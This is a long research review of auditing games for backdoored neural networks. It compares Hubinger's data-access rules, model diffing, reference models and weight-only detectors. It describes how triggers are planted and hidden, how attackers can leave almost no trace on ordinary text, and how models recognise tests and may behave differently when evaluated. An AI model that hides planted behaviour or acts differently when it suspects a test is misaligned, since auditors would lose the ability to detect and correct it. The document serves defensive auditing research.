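An optimiser can find inputs that make almost any network fail, even one with no planted behaviour, so a failure is weak evidence of planting unless clean networks resist the same search. Wang and colleagues could set a threshold for their detector because they had clean networks to compare with. An auditor with only one unfamiliar model doesn't know how large a response is normal.

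The optimised input may also be impossible to interpret. Casper and colleagues note that people often find such images hard to describe. Even when an image seems to show something, the network may be responding to a different pattern that people can't see. An auditor might then report that strawberries cause the error when the cause is a faint texture in the synthesised strawberry.

One of their new tools, SNAFUE, is meant to solve this by using synthetic images to find natural ones. It first optimises ten patches that make the network give a chosen wrong label. It then compares the network's activations on these patches with its activations on about 265,000 natural images. It selects the 300 natural images whose activations are most similar to those of a synthetic patch, leaving out those that already look like the chosen label to the network. Of these, it keeps the ten that cause the error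 most strongly when pasted into other pictures.

In this way, the tool found that the network mistakes photocopiers for printers when there is a cat in the picture, and tandem bicycles for tricycles when there is a young child. Nobody had planted these errors, and they are easy to describe. A user could plausibly take such a photograph. The pasted picture is still synthetic, though both of its parts are natural, and the object may not be where it would normally appear.

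The method was much less successful when the two labels had little in common. The researchers looked for natural images that would make the network classify clothing as vehicles or road signs. The synthetic patches usually worked on more than half of the pictures, but only one of the 1,000 natural images did. So most of the failures the optimiser found in this experiment had no close natural equivalent in the collection. A user might never encounter them by accident, but an adversary could still print a synthetic patch and use it.

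### Tests that look like tests

A model may also behave differently on a constructed prompt because it recognises that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) compared OpenAI's usual evaluations with prompts from real use. The researchers took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had new models write the next reply. The models showed far less awareness of being evaluated on these prompts than on the usual evaluations, and about as much as in real traffic.

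The real prompts also better predicted what a model would do after release. In 13 cases, some kind of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The real prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases, and a set of "challenging prompts" did so in seven. The challenging prompts also came from real users, so both sets are natural data. The difference is that OpenAI selected the challenging prompts because earlier models had misbehaved on them.

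The researchers set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003 per cent of traffic, the limit that the rule of three gives for 100,000 clean samples. A planted behaviour with a rarer trigger could go unnoticed, and the auditor might need constructed prompts to find it. Real prompts are also hard to reuse when a model depends on tools such as a calculator or a search engine. The forecast for one kind of calculator misuse was 21 times too low.

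Models can often identify tests when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on whether they could tell 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 of real use. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three large developers did better than that developer's older ones.

Some of this may not be recognition of tests. Coding sessions and similar tasks made up 44 per cent of the real transcripts but only 24 per cent of the evaluations, so a model could do fairly well by telling coding sessions from quiz questions. Li and colleagues also found that 11 per cent of the variation in scores for real conversations depended on which model wrote the replies, and that Claude's replies seemed most like real use. They partly corrected for this. They did not measure whether models think about being tested when nobody raises the subject.

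Models' activations also differ between tests and real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of six open-weight models and reached an AUROC above 0.7 with each. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used a similar method and concluded that models may easily recognize current deception tests as artificial.

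A model told that it is in real use may still suspect a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still put the probability that they were being evaluated at 15 to 55 per cent. The paper suggests that the wording of the prompts revealed the test.

More realistic wording may not be enough to stop a model from suspecting a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes clues in the environment, such as unconvincing files, from clues in the task itself. Developers can improve the files, but many dangerous tasks are ones that nobody currently gives to a model, so a model could reasonably suspect a test however good the details are. An auditor looking for dangerous behaviour will often need to use these tasks.

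Whether a model recognises a test matters to an auditing game only if the planted behaviour depends on that recognition. Every target in *AuditBench* misbehaves on constructed prompts, so the benchmark can't measure how much less an auditor would discover if a model hid its behaviour during tests. A transparency tool might make constructed prompts more useful against such a model. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers altered the activations associated with recognising a test and changed how safely the model behaved. An auditor could use this method to suppress the recognition before running a constructed prompt. But as with the altered couplet about the rabbit, there may be no real input that would put the model in that state.

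## Internet-only, single-source and mixed rules

Hubinger offered his limits on inputs as fallbacks, in case attackers couldn't hide behaviours from an auditor who tests freely. He started with the internet-only rule, then suggested the single-source rule and finally the mixed rule, which he thought might be the best. The mixed rule is looser than the internet-only rule in one way and stricter in another. It lets the auditor write any prompt, which the internet-only rule forbids, and its only restriction is that natural data must come from one source. If that source is Reddit, the auditor can't use Wikipedia, which the internet-only rule allows.

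Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, also count a free choice of inputs as part of black-box access. By that definition, all three rules give the auditor less than black-box access, even though the auditor has the weights. Cen and Alur argue that real auditors need at least black-box access, partly because it lets them try extreme situations that have not yet appeared in natural datasets. A judge in an auditing game would restrict inputs only to make the game a better test of tools, and an audit with that restriction would be a poor way to check a model before release.

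### What the attacker has to achieve

When the auditor has no restrictions, the attacker has to hide the behaviour from every test the auditor is likely to think of. The auditor can run benchmarks, chat with the target, have another model write prompts, run an optimiser and use any transparency tool. If the auditor succeeds, showing that the tool helped still requires a comparison with an auditor who didn't have it. A failure is informative even without that comparison.

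Under the internet-only rule, the attacker only has to corrupt the model's behaviour in a situation that appears nowhere online, such as a prompt containing a made-up password, which is easy to invent. A password would also defeat most unrestricted testing, since nobody would guess it. For this kind of trigger, the rule mainly prevents the auditor from using an optimiser, which might have built something like the password from the model's gradients.

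The rule makes more difference to triggers that people could describe but have never written down, such as the Portuguese request for a lentil dish for eleven. An auditor who suspected such a trigger could type it in a free game but not in an internet-only one. However, the attacker can't be sure that a natural-sounding trigger is absent from the internet, because nobody can search all of it.

Hubinger worded the rule to cover fine-tuning data as well as prompts. An auditor might train the target further on a subject to see how quickly it learns, but would have to use existing text. The rule excludes feature visualisation, optimised triggers and most activation patching. Tools that read the weights, or read activations on any prompt, still work. If the auditor describes a behaviour whose trigger is absent from the internet, ordinary testing can't have set it off, so the auditor probably found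 it with the tools.

The single-source rule makes the attacker's job easiest. In Hubinger's version, the auditor has only text from Reddit and must find attacks that affect the model only on other text. The attacker's job is still harder than it seems, because Reddit users discuss almost everything and often quote other websites. To find a trigger that doesn't appear on Reddit, the attacker may have to use an obscure subject or an unusual format, such as the layout of a land register.

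The single-source rule also weakens some of the tools it permits. For example, an auditor limited to one source can't follow Bolukbasi and colleagues' recommendation to check a neuron's interpretation on several datasets.

A sparse autoencoder trained only on the permitted source might lack a feature for the subject that matters, but other features may still partly represent it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that a single feature worked well for detecting "tench", a freshwater fish, when the training data included it. When the researchers left tench out, combinations of features learned from other classes could still partly recover it. An auditor might therefore find weak signs of a subject that the source never mentions, spread across several features, though according to the paper such a representation may be incomplete. If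 the auditor fails under this rule, we can't tell whether the tool is bad or the source was too narrow for it.

Under the mixed rule, the attacker needs a trigger that is missing from the named source and that the auditor won't think to write. All the tools have the inputs they need, so a failure is stronger evidence against a tool than it would be under the single-source rule. A success is harder to interpret, because the auditor may simply have typed a good question.

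| Rule | What the attacker needs | Ordinary testing that remains | Tools that stop working | What a success shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any input | A behaviour that no likely test exposes | All of it | None | Little without a comparison auditor | Testing and tools both fell short |
| Internet-only | A trigger that appears nowhere online | Any existing text, including most short questions | Feature visualisation, optimised triggers, most patching | That the tools worked, if the trigger really was absent | The permitted tools fell short; the others had no chance |
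| Single-source | A trigger outside one source | Text from that source | The same ones; tools that rely on a corpus get worse | That the tools worked, if the source really lacked the trigger | Little, since the source may have crippled the tool |
| Mixed | A trigger outside the source that the auditor won't think to write | Anything the auditor can write, plus one source | None | A good tool or a good guess | Tools and invented prompts both fell short |

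### The missing word "transformer"

Hubinger's third example shows how much an audit can depend on its data source. An attacker trains a language model on data with every mention of transformer-based language models removed. (The transformer is the design behind nearly all current language models, including BERT.) The auditor runs the target on all of Wikipedia and finds suspiciously low accuracy on the page about machine learning. The auditor then inspects the model's memories and learns that it understands machine learning in general but not what a transformer is. Direct questions confirm that the model can explain BERT but doesn't know the word "transformer".

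Accuracy on a page usually means how well the model predicts each next token. If the page has T tokens and the model gives the correct one at position t a probability of pₜ, the average loss is

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln pₜ.

A higher loss means that the model gave the page's tokens lower probabilities. Suppose the page has 2,000 tokens, and an ordinary model has an average loss of 2.00. The word "transformer" occurs 20 times. The ordinary model gives it a probability of one in five each time, and the altered model gives it one in 10,000. Each occurrence adds ln 2,000, or about 7.6, to the altered model's total loss. The 20 occurrences add 152, which raises the average from 2.00 to only about 2.08.

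Ordinary pages probably differ from one another by far more than that. The altered model would also give the word a higher probability after it had appeared a few times on the page, which would shrink the gap further. The auditor in Hubinger's story would therefore do better to list the most surprising individual words than to rank whole pages, unless the missing knowledge also made the surrounding sentences hard to predict.

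With no restrictions, the audit proceeds as Hubinger describes. The tool supplies the middle step, but an auditor who had noticed the machine learning page could have skipped that step and asked the model to define the page's main terms.

The internet-only rule makes little difference. Wikipedia is online, and so are questions such as "How does BERT work?" When an attack removes knowledge from a model, the auditor can probably find that knowledge online too. A model's ignorance is suspicious only if the model would normally have learned the missing material, and language models learn mostly from web text. The exception is an attack that removes something models learn from offline books or private data.

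A single-source rule that names Reddit doesn't protect the attacker either, because people on Reddit discuss transformers at length. The judge would have to pick a source where people don't discuss them, such as a cookery forum. Then no permitted input would produce an error, and the auditor would have to find the gap by reading the weights. That is difficult because a list of the knowledge found in a model doesn't show what is missing. Hubinger remarked in the proposal that the transparency tools of the time tended to do this poorly. An auditor who found the gap would provide good evidence that the tool works.

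Now suppose the judge keeps the cookery forum but applies the mixed rule. The auditor still can't run the model on Wikipedia, but can type "What is a transformer in machine learning?" The model might describe the electrical device, and a question about BERT would remove any remaining doubt. The attack works only until the auditor thinks of asking about language models, which might take a minute for someone who works on them. If the attacker had instead removed the history of a minor Estonian railway, the auditor might never think to ask about it, whereas running the model on Wikipedia would at least have covered that page.

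### One trigger in two sources

For example, suppose that the target makes up facts whenever a text contains the Latin name of a lichen, and that such names occur in one of every 20,000 Wikipedia pages and one of every 10 million Reddit posts. The judge lets the auditor run the model on 200,000 natural documents, which the auditor draws at random.

The auditor can expect 200,000 ÷ 20,000 = 10 documents with the trigger from Wikipedia, and the chance of getting none is about one in 22,000. The expected number from Reddit is 200,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.02, so the chance of getting at least one is about 2 per cent. The auditor would need 100 million Reddit posts to expect ten hits. The target, the tools and the auditor's skill are the same in both cases, so whether the auditor sees the behaviour depends almost entirely on the source.

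Under the internet-only rule, the auditor can choose between these two sources, perhaps without knowing how much the choice matters. The single-source rule fixes the source but still lets the auditor choose what to read within it. Suppose Reddit has a forum for lichen enthusiasts where one post in 50 gives a Latin name. An auditor who suspects lichens can read 200 posts there and expect to find four that do. A judge who wants to keep the trigger out of the auditor's reach therefore has to consider how often it appears in the part of the source where it is most common, as well as its average frequency across the source.

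### Writing an imitation encyclopedia

The weakness of the mixed rule is that an auditor can use a language model to produce something like Wikipedia. Most large language models were trained on Wikipedia, so one could generate 200,000 encyclopedia entries for the audit, and every entry would count as synthetic.

How well the imitation works depends on how often the helper model writes about the right subject, and how often such an entry contains the trigger. Call these shares q and r. With n entries,

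expected hits = n × q × r.

Suppose the helper gets no hint and writes about lichens in one entry out of 100,000, and half of those entries give a Latin name. Then 200,000 entries produce 200,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/2 = 1 expected hit, with about a 63 per cent chance of at least one. The expected number of hits is a tenth of what Wikipedia would provide, but 50 times what Reddit would. If the auditor asks for entries about lichens, a handful will be enough to get a hit.

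The *AuditBench* results suggest that a helper's prompts can be very effective. When the trigger is a subject or style that the auditor can name, banning natural text that contains it seems to restrain the auditor very little.

One good reply is that imitation still requires somebody to think of the topic. When an auditor runs the target on all of Wikipedia, the millions of people who wrote it have already chosen the subjects, including many that no auditor would choose. A helper given no hint will tend to repeat popular subjects. The figure of one entry in 100,000 for lichens is a guess, and the true share for the Estonian railway might be zero.

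The other reply is that a real page can expose missing knowledge because it records things the model should have learned, while an invented page may record things nobody could have learned. If the helper makes up the railway's opening date, an honest target will predict it as poorly as an altered target does.

A standard result in information theory makes this more precise. If a writer produces text according to a distribution P, and the target predicts it with a distribution Q, then

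expected loss = H(P) + D(P‖Q).

H(P) is the unpredictability of the writer's own text. D(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the target's predictions differ from the writer's. If the target writes the encyclopedia itself, P equals Q and the divergence is zero. The target's average surprisal on its own text about transformers is then just H(P), however little it knows about them, so the auditor would have to recognise the errors by reading.

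If another model writes the entries, the divergence reflects knowledge that the writer has and the target lacks, but also the writer's mistakes and habits of style. The exercise then becomes a comparison between two models. Hubinger saw a similar danger with reference models, and said that an auditor restricted to certain data shouldn't be able to compare the target with a model trained on other data. By the same reasoning, a judge who forbids Wikipedia should also forbid helpers that learned from it. That would exclude nearly every capable language model, including those Hubinger hoped to train as auditors, as well as human auditors, who have also read Wikipedia.

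The mixed rule therefore limits an auditor who has no idea what to look for. It also protects attacks on obscure facts, but gives little protection to attacks on familiar subjects, such as the capitals of countries.

A judge could close some of this gap by allowing synthetic inputs only inside named tools and hiding the target's replies to them. The auditor could still see the pictures from feature visualisation but couldn't get answers to typed questions. This seems closer to what Hubinger wanted. The rule would be awkward for activation patching, though, because its result is a change in the model's prediction, and the judge would have to decide how much of that prediction to reveal.

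### Random samples, natural pools and constructed inputs

Computer scientists have studied a simpler version of this problem in property testing, where a tester tries to determine whether an unknown function has some property by checking as few of its values as possible. *Active Property Testing* (Balcan, Blais and colleagues, 2011) compares testers that differ in which inputs they may use.

Let f be a function that answers yes or no to every input, and let D be the distribution that natural inputs come from. The distance between f and the property is the smallest share of natural inputs on which someone would have to change f's answers to give it the property:

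distance = min over g with the property of Pr[f(x) ≠ g(x)], with x drawn from D.

The tester must accept f with probability at least 2/3 if f has the property, and reject it with probability at least 2/3 if the distance is ε or more. If the distance is greater than 0 but less than ε, either answer is acceptable.

A passive tester sees f's answers on random draws from D. An active tester draws a large pool of inputs from D and chooses which of them to query f on, and only those queries count toward its total. A standard tester can query f on any input, including one it made up. These correspond roughly to an auditor who tests on random Reddit posts, one who picks posts from an archive, and one who may write any input.

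Balcan and colleagues designed the active model for problems where made-up inputs are useless. Researchers can test any patient in a database for a disease, but they can't test whether that patient would still have it if he were taller. A language model will respond to any text, so an auditor faces this limit only if a judge imposes it.

A standard tester never needs more queries than an active one, and an active tester never needs more than a passive one, because a tester with more freedom can simulate one with less. The gaps can be large. The table shows how the number of queries grows for three properties.

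| Property | Any constructed input | Choice from a natural pool | Random natural inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer copies one of n input bits (a "dictator" function) | At most about 1/ε | At least about log n | At least about log n |
| The inputs that get a yes form at most d intervals on a line | At most about 1/ε⁴ | At most about 1/ε⁴ | At least about √d |
| The answer depends on whether a weighted sum of n numbers passes a threshold | Constant | Between about n^(1/3) and √n | About √n |

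The dictator function, which always outputs one particular bit of its input, shows why it helps a tester to construct inputs. Suppose inputs have a million bits, and the tester sees the function's answers on ten random inputs. There are 1,024 possible patterns of ten answers, and about 977 of the million bit positions will match any given pattern. On those ten inputs, a function that answered at random would therefore look just like a dictator.

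To test whether a function f copies a single bit of its input, a tester who can construct inputs can take two of them, x and y, and make a third whose bits are 1 exactly where x and y differ. If f copies a single bit, its output on the third input must be 1 exactly when its outputs on x and y differ. A random function breaks this rule half the time. Some functions that combine several bits can also pass, so a full test needs a further check. A pool of natural inputs will almost never contain the third input, just as the web rarely contains two prompts that differ in a single respect.

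Social scientists also construct inputs of this kind. Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, describe an experiment published in 2004 by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés that were identical except for the name. Résumés with White-sounding names got 50 per cent more callbacks. Real applicants differ in too many other ways to allow such a clean comparison.

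In the intervals example, a large natural pool is enough, and the tester doesn't have to construct any inputs. A function with few intervals rarely changes its answer between neighbouring points, so the active tester picks pairs of very close points from its pool, gets the answers for both and counts the disagreements. The number of pairs it needs doesn't depend on d. A passive tester has to get answers for random points until some happen to fall close together, which takes about √d points. An auditor with a web archive could try something similar with two versions of the same page.

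The mixed rule corresponds to distribution-free testing, which Halevy and Kushilevitz introduced. The tester draws some inputs from an unknown distribution and may also query any others. It needs only a constant number of queries for dictator functions, fewer than the active tester, but it can do worse than the active tester for intervals.

Balcan and colleagues prove the second result by choosing either d or 10d random points on a line and letting natural inputs come only from those points. The function gives random answers at those points and "no" everywhere else. With d points the function always has the property, and with 10d points it is usually far from it. Inputs that the tester makes up don't help, because they miss the chosen points and the answer is always "no". The tester learns only from natural draws, and needs about √d of them before any point comes up twice.

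This resembles the disagreement about imitation encyclopedias. Freely constructed inputs are powerful when the behaviour follows a pattern across many inputs, but useless when the evidence lies in particular facts that the auditor can't invent.

However, the comparison fails for rare triggers, and the favourable counts in the table are not useful for assessing them. Property testers only have to reject functions that are wrong on at least a share ε of natural inputs. For a trigger that occurs once in 10 million documents, ε is 10⁻⁷, so a bound of 1/ε⁴ comes to 10²⁸ queries.

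An even more basic difference is where faults count. An active tester must accept a function that behaves properly on D, however badly it behaves elsewhere. Under the single-source rule, an attacker deliberately puts the fault outside D, and the auditor must find it. That task would be impossible by definition in property testing, but an auditor can attempt it because auditors also have the weights, which property testers don't. The theory compares forms of ordinary testing and doesn't cover transparency tools. Property testers also give only a yes-or-no answer about an exactly stated property, whereas an auditor has to describe an unknown fault in words.

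### Whether anyone has used these rules

No published audit appears to have applied the internet-only, single-source or mixed rule as Hubinger wrote it. Taylor and colleagues, for example, limited their auditors' hours instead.

The trial game that Taylor and colleagues held before their main one shows how a data rule might have affected an audit. The auditors had 40 person-hours for five models. They varied the prompts, asked follow-up questions and posed as different kinds of user. They became suspicious of one sandbagging model, Beren, when it claimed that ice is a mixture of gases. It did so on a set of science questions outside the game's formal evaluations. The result didn't repeat consistently, and the auditors judged it suspicious but not conclusive. If the judge had limited them to the official test sets, they wouldn't have had this clue.

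New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, comes closer to a data rule, though for a different purpose. It requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias every year. As Cen and Alur explain, the auditor must use historical data from the tool's use. The auditor may use synthetic inputs or other test data only if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result, and the published summary must then include the reason for using test data and its source.

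This puts natural data first and makes synthetic inputs the exception, nearly the reverse of the mixed rule. That order suits measuring how a tool treated real applicants. But the auditor is not allowed to infer an applicant's race or sex if the records omit it, so even an employer with many records may need synthetic data. Cen and Alur point out that the law doesn't specify how to construct that data, and that different methods could produce very different findings.

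The experiment by Karvonen and colleagues is probably the closest to the single-source rule. About nine in ten of their prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A language model, the predictor, received one transcript and a claim that a particular edit to the prompt would change some behaviour in the response. It then estimated the probability that the claim was true. The predictor could use a transparency tool on the target model up to five times, but couldn't edit the prompt or alter activations, which ruled out steering and activation patching.

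The researchers already knew the answers because they had run the edits themselves. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by 15 points or less. The setup didn't allow the obvious test, so a tool had ample opportunity to be useful. It differed from Hubinger's game because there was no attacker or planted behaviour, and the predictor couldn't choose its transcript.

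The three tools gave no uplift with predictors from any of three developers, nor did they after another model had spent a night adjusting each tool's prompts and settings. Their output changed the predictor's answers, but the improvements and errors cancelled out. The output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but almost never linked them as cause and effect. Output from the tool that describes activations in words contained an explicit causal statement for only 0.6 per cent of the claims in which the edit mattered.

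This counts against the worry that restricting inputs will automatically make the tools look better than they are. It also suggests that when auditors can't edit prompts, tools for reading activations don't easily make up for the loss.

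## Reference models, compute limits and audits without running the model

The internet-only, single-source and mixed rules restrict the text that an auditor may run the target on. An auditor can get round all of them with a reference model, a second model without the planted behaviour. Comparing the two models to look for the behaviour is called model diffing. It is also a form of data access, because the reference model contains information from its training text.

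Hubinger thought it fair for auditors to train their own baseline for this purpose. But if the rules restrict the auditor's data, the baseline must be trained only on the permitted data. His ban on giving the auditor the attacker's starting model still applies.

### What a reference model gives away

Suppose the auditor may use only text from a cookery forum to test the target that has not learned the word "transformer". No text on the forum produces an error. The auditor downloads a public model trained on the whole web and runs both models on a forum post that begins "My brother builds AI systems based on". Both models assign probabilities even to words that never appear on the forum, so the auditor can compare those too. If the public model gives "transformer" a probability of one in 50 and the target gives it one in 100,000, the auditor has found the gap without running the target on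 any forbidden text.

A baseline trained only on the cookery forum wouldn't reveal this, because it wouldn't have learned about transformers either. It would also be nearly useless, because it would differ from the target on almost every subject except food. Apart from the expense of training, Hubinger's rule is therefore a small handicap for the auditor under the internet-only rule, but a large one under a narrow single-source rule. The judge can apply Hubinger's rule to a ready-made model only if they know what text it was trained on, which developers often don't publish.

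The ban on the attacker's starting model has a different purpose, which is to stop the auditor from isolating the attacker's changes by subtracting that model from the target. Subtracting a model trained separately on the same text would not isolate them, because the two models would also differ in many other ways.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, describe a way to build a reference without the exact starting model. The auditor takes a public model that seems clean and fine-tunes it to reproduce the target's activations on about 10,000 ordinary chatbot prompts. Training minimises

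Σ ‖h(reference) − h(target)‖²,

where h is the activation at a given layer and the sum runs over all prompts and layers. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and looks for those where the activations still differ. The ordinary prompts almost certainly lack the trigger, so the reference learns how the target normally behaves but not the planted behaviour.

One of their targets quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 518 groups of test prompts, the group about Harry Potter showed the largest difference, although just mentioning the books didn't trigger the behaviour. A language model wrote the test prompts without being told about any trigger, but the researchers asked for a few groups close to a trigger. The researchers don't expect the method to locate a trigger with no meaning, such as a password, because no other prompts resemble it.

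If the 10,000 ordinary prompts had included many from obsessive fans, the reference model would have learned to quote Voldemort too, and the difference would have disappeared. The auditor therefore benefits here from a reference trained on less data. But the public model was also trained separately on web data, so Hubinger's rule would exclude it from a single-source game.

### Traces on unrelated text

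Comparing a model with a reference model can reveal a planted behaviour even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. Twenty had been trained on made-up documents containing false facts, for example about baking cakes. Six had been trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, and six had been trained to play a game in which they had to hide a word. The last had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers.

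The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. They recorded the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens of each sample, and averaged the difference at each position j:

δⱼ = (1/10,000) × Σ [hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(original)].

The subject of any one sample has little effect on this average, which mostly reflects what the fine-tuning changed everywhere.

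The researchers used the logit lens and a method called Patchscope to turn the vector δ into words. Patchscope inserts a scaled copy of δ into a prompt that repeats words in pairs, so that the model tends to name whatever δ represents. For the cat model, the most likely tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Across the different kinds of model, 20 to 80 per cent of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning.

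The researchers also steered the fine-tuned models with a multiple of δ while the models answered ordinary questions. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cat model wrote about a "cozy cat coffee". The steered answers were generally very similar to the fine-tuning data, although the researchers had not used that data to produce them.

An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out the purpose of each fine-tuning. It identified the broad purpose for 91 per cent of the models when it had the tokens, the steered answers and up to five prompts of its own. Without the tokens and steered answers, it identified 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts. An agent that had the tokens and steered answers but sent no prompts reached 82 per cent. The details were harder to identify. The agent that reached 91 per cent scored at least four out of five for only 30 per cent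 of the models, compared with 1 per cent for the 50-prompt agent.

Both kinds of agent sent each prompt to the original model as well as the fine-tuned one. The gap between 91 and 39 per cent therefore measures how much activation differences add for an agent that can already compare the two models' answers, not the value of having a reference model.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. All the examples in a narrow fine-tuning set share a subject, so a model can predict them better by always favouring that subject. When the researchers removed this constant bias from three models, predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data but improved on ordinary text in two of the three.

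If this explanation is right, more varied training should leave weaker traces. The researchers tested this by mixing ordinary documents with 40,000 documents about false facts. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents weakened the traces considerably, and with 40,000 no agent averaged more than two out of five. One of the three models tested also learned the false facts noticeably less well, so hiding the traces this way may make the attacker's training less effective. Broad training, the kind that turns a model into a chatbot, left little or no trace.

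The agent did not need the exact starting model. When the researchers repeated the test for five false facts in two models, using an earlier version from before chatbot training as the reference, the agent did about as well as before. Withholding only the exact starting model therefore does little to limit an auditor if closely related models are public.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses only the models' outputs. At each position in a text, the method calculates how much fine-tuning raised the score of every possible next token. It records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then ranks tokens by how often they were recorded. It found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every tested mixture of ordinary and false documents, including one with two ordinary documents for each false one.

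They also tried it on the recreated model from Marks and colleagues' auditing game. On general web text, it found tokens related to about a third of the 52 supposed biases. One of these tokens was "chocolate". The model had learned the claim that reward models give any recipe a higher score if it includes chocolate.

If a behaviour leaves traces like these, it hardly matters which text the auditor may use. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained a model to bring up whales whenever a prompt contained a code word. The model did so in 94 per cent of its answers to such prompts and in none of its other answers. Yet when they ran Diff Mining on ordinary text, "whale" came first on the method's list. An auditor looking for answers that brought up whales would have found none with any amount of Reddit or Wikipedia text, because the code word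 appears in neither. With the original model for comparison, the opening words of a thousand posts from either site would probably have been enough to reveal the trace.

In such a game, the judge restricts the auditor most by withholding the starting model and its relatives, because the auditor's best method depends on them. This is true even if the auditor may use the whole internet. If the auditor has the starting model, being limited to Reddit data is a very small restriction.

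The source of the text still matters for some behaviours. One of the 52 biases concerned colour words in Spanish answers, and colour tokens emerged when Kocher and colleagues switched to Spanish or multilingual text. A set of maths problems revealed a bias about writing probabilities as odds. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that an attacker can train a model to leave almost no trace on ordinary text, in which case comparing activations or outputs usually fails. The auditor then needs text that contains the trigger, so the data rules matter as much as before.

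### Limits on computation

Hubinger suggested limiting how much text the auditor may run, limiting the size of any reference model, or forbidding the auditor to run the target at all, in case data rules still left the attacker's task too hard. The table shows what would still work under each restriction. It assumes the other rules stay the same, except where it mentions the starting model.

| Restriction | Ordinary testing | Tools that use activations or gradients | Comparison with a reference |
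|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the amount of text | A few well-chosen prompts | Work on a few prompts; long optimisations and searches of a large corpus don't | Works, since it needs little text |
| Smaller reference models only | Unaffected | Unaffected | Outputs only, if both models use the same tokens |
| No running the target | None | None | Weights only, and only if the judge allows the starting model or a close relative |

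A compute cap severely limits blind searching but barely affects model diffing. With its recommended settings, Diff Mining reads the first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts, or 30,000 tokens. The activation method needs 50,000, which is not much more. An auditor who used 30,000 tokens to look for errors could read just 60 documents of 500 tokens each. By the rule of three, finding nothing in 60 documents shows only that the trigger occurs in fewer than about 5 per cent of documents.

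A cap also does little to stop an auditor who has a good idea to test, because asking for the capital of Peru takes only a few tokens. The cap could make the game a better test of tools, since a tool that suggests what to ask is more useful when runs are scarce. Similarly, RelP helped more in *Pando* when the auditor saw fewer examples.

The judge has to decide whether a compute limit covers only runs of the target model or all the computation the auditor uses. In Haselhorst and colleagues' method, the auditor runs the target on only about 15,000 prompts but also fine-tunes an entire second model. A cap on runs of the target would leave out most of that computation.

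An auditor limited to smaller reference models is in a similar position to a developer whose trusted models are all weaker than the one under suspicion. A smaller model usually has fewer layers and shorter activation vectors, so the auditor can't simply subtract its weights or activations from the target's. The auditor can still compare outputs, but the results will be harder to interpret, because a larger model has learned more and this alone changes the probabilities it gives many words.

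Limiting model size is also a poor substitute for a rule about data. A small model trained on the whole web will know the capital of Peru, though it may not know the history of a minor Estonian railway. So the limit, like the mixed rule, mainly protects attacks on obscure facts.

### Reading the weights alone

In Hubinger's strictest version, the auditor has the target model's weights but may not run it. Researchers who study trojans have worked on a similar problem for years. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes classifiers trained on the weights of many models, each labelled clean or poisoned. These classifiers can label a new model without testing its behaviour, provided that the weights of clean and poisoned models follow different patterns.

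Recent detectors of this kind do very well on LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weight changes that people share online and add to a public model. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) summarised each adapter in 20 numbers, five for each of four types of matrix. A simple classifier trained on these numbers made no mistakes on new adapters for three families of language model.

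*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports perfect separation on its own set of adapters, using simple measures of how large the weight changes were. The paper contrasts this with a detector that runs each adapter on test prompts, which works only if some of those prompts resemble the unknown trigger.

These results are less relevant to Hubinger's game than they seem. An adapter is the difference between the original model and the fine-tuned one, so anyone who has it has what Hubinger wanted to withhold. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also trained their classifier on adapters they had labelled, whereas Hubinger's auditor may never have seen a similar attack. Like the trojan detectors for image classifiers, these detectors don't describe the planted behaviour.

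Petrowitsch and colleagues come closer to providing a description. They take the matrices through which each layer adds its results to the activations, and subtract the original model's version from the target's. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the difference into simple parts:

ΔW = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

When the units inside the layer match the pattern vᵢ, the changed weights add the vector uᵢ, scaled by σᵢ, to the activations. The researchers keep the four largest parts from each matrix and convert each uᵢ into a ranked list of words. The most successful version produces this list by estimating how a small push in the direction uᵢ would affect the original model's final output, averaged over ordinary text. It requires running the original model but never the target.

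The researchers tested the method on five backdoors, one of them installed in two ways, which gave six models. They also made a version of each model designed to leave no trace on ordinary text. For 11 of the 12 models, a word related to the planted behaviour was among the first ten on the combined list. For the whale model, "whale" came first, followed by "the" and "for". The researchers knew which words to look for, but an auditor would have to pick them out without that knowledge.

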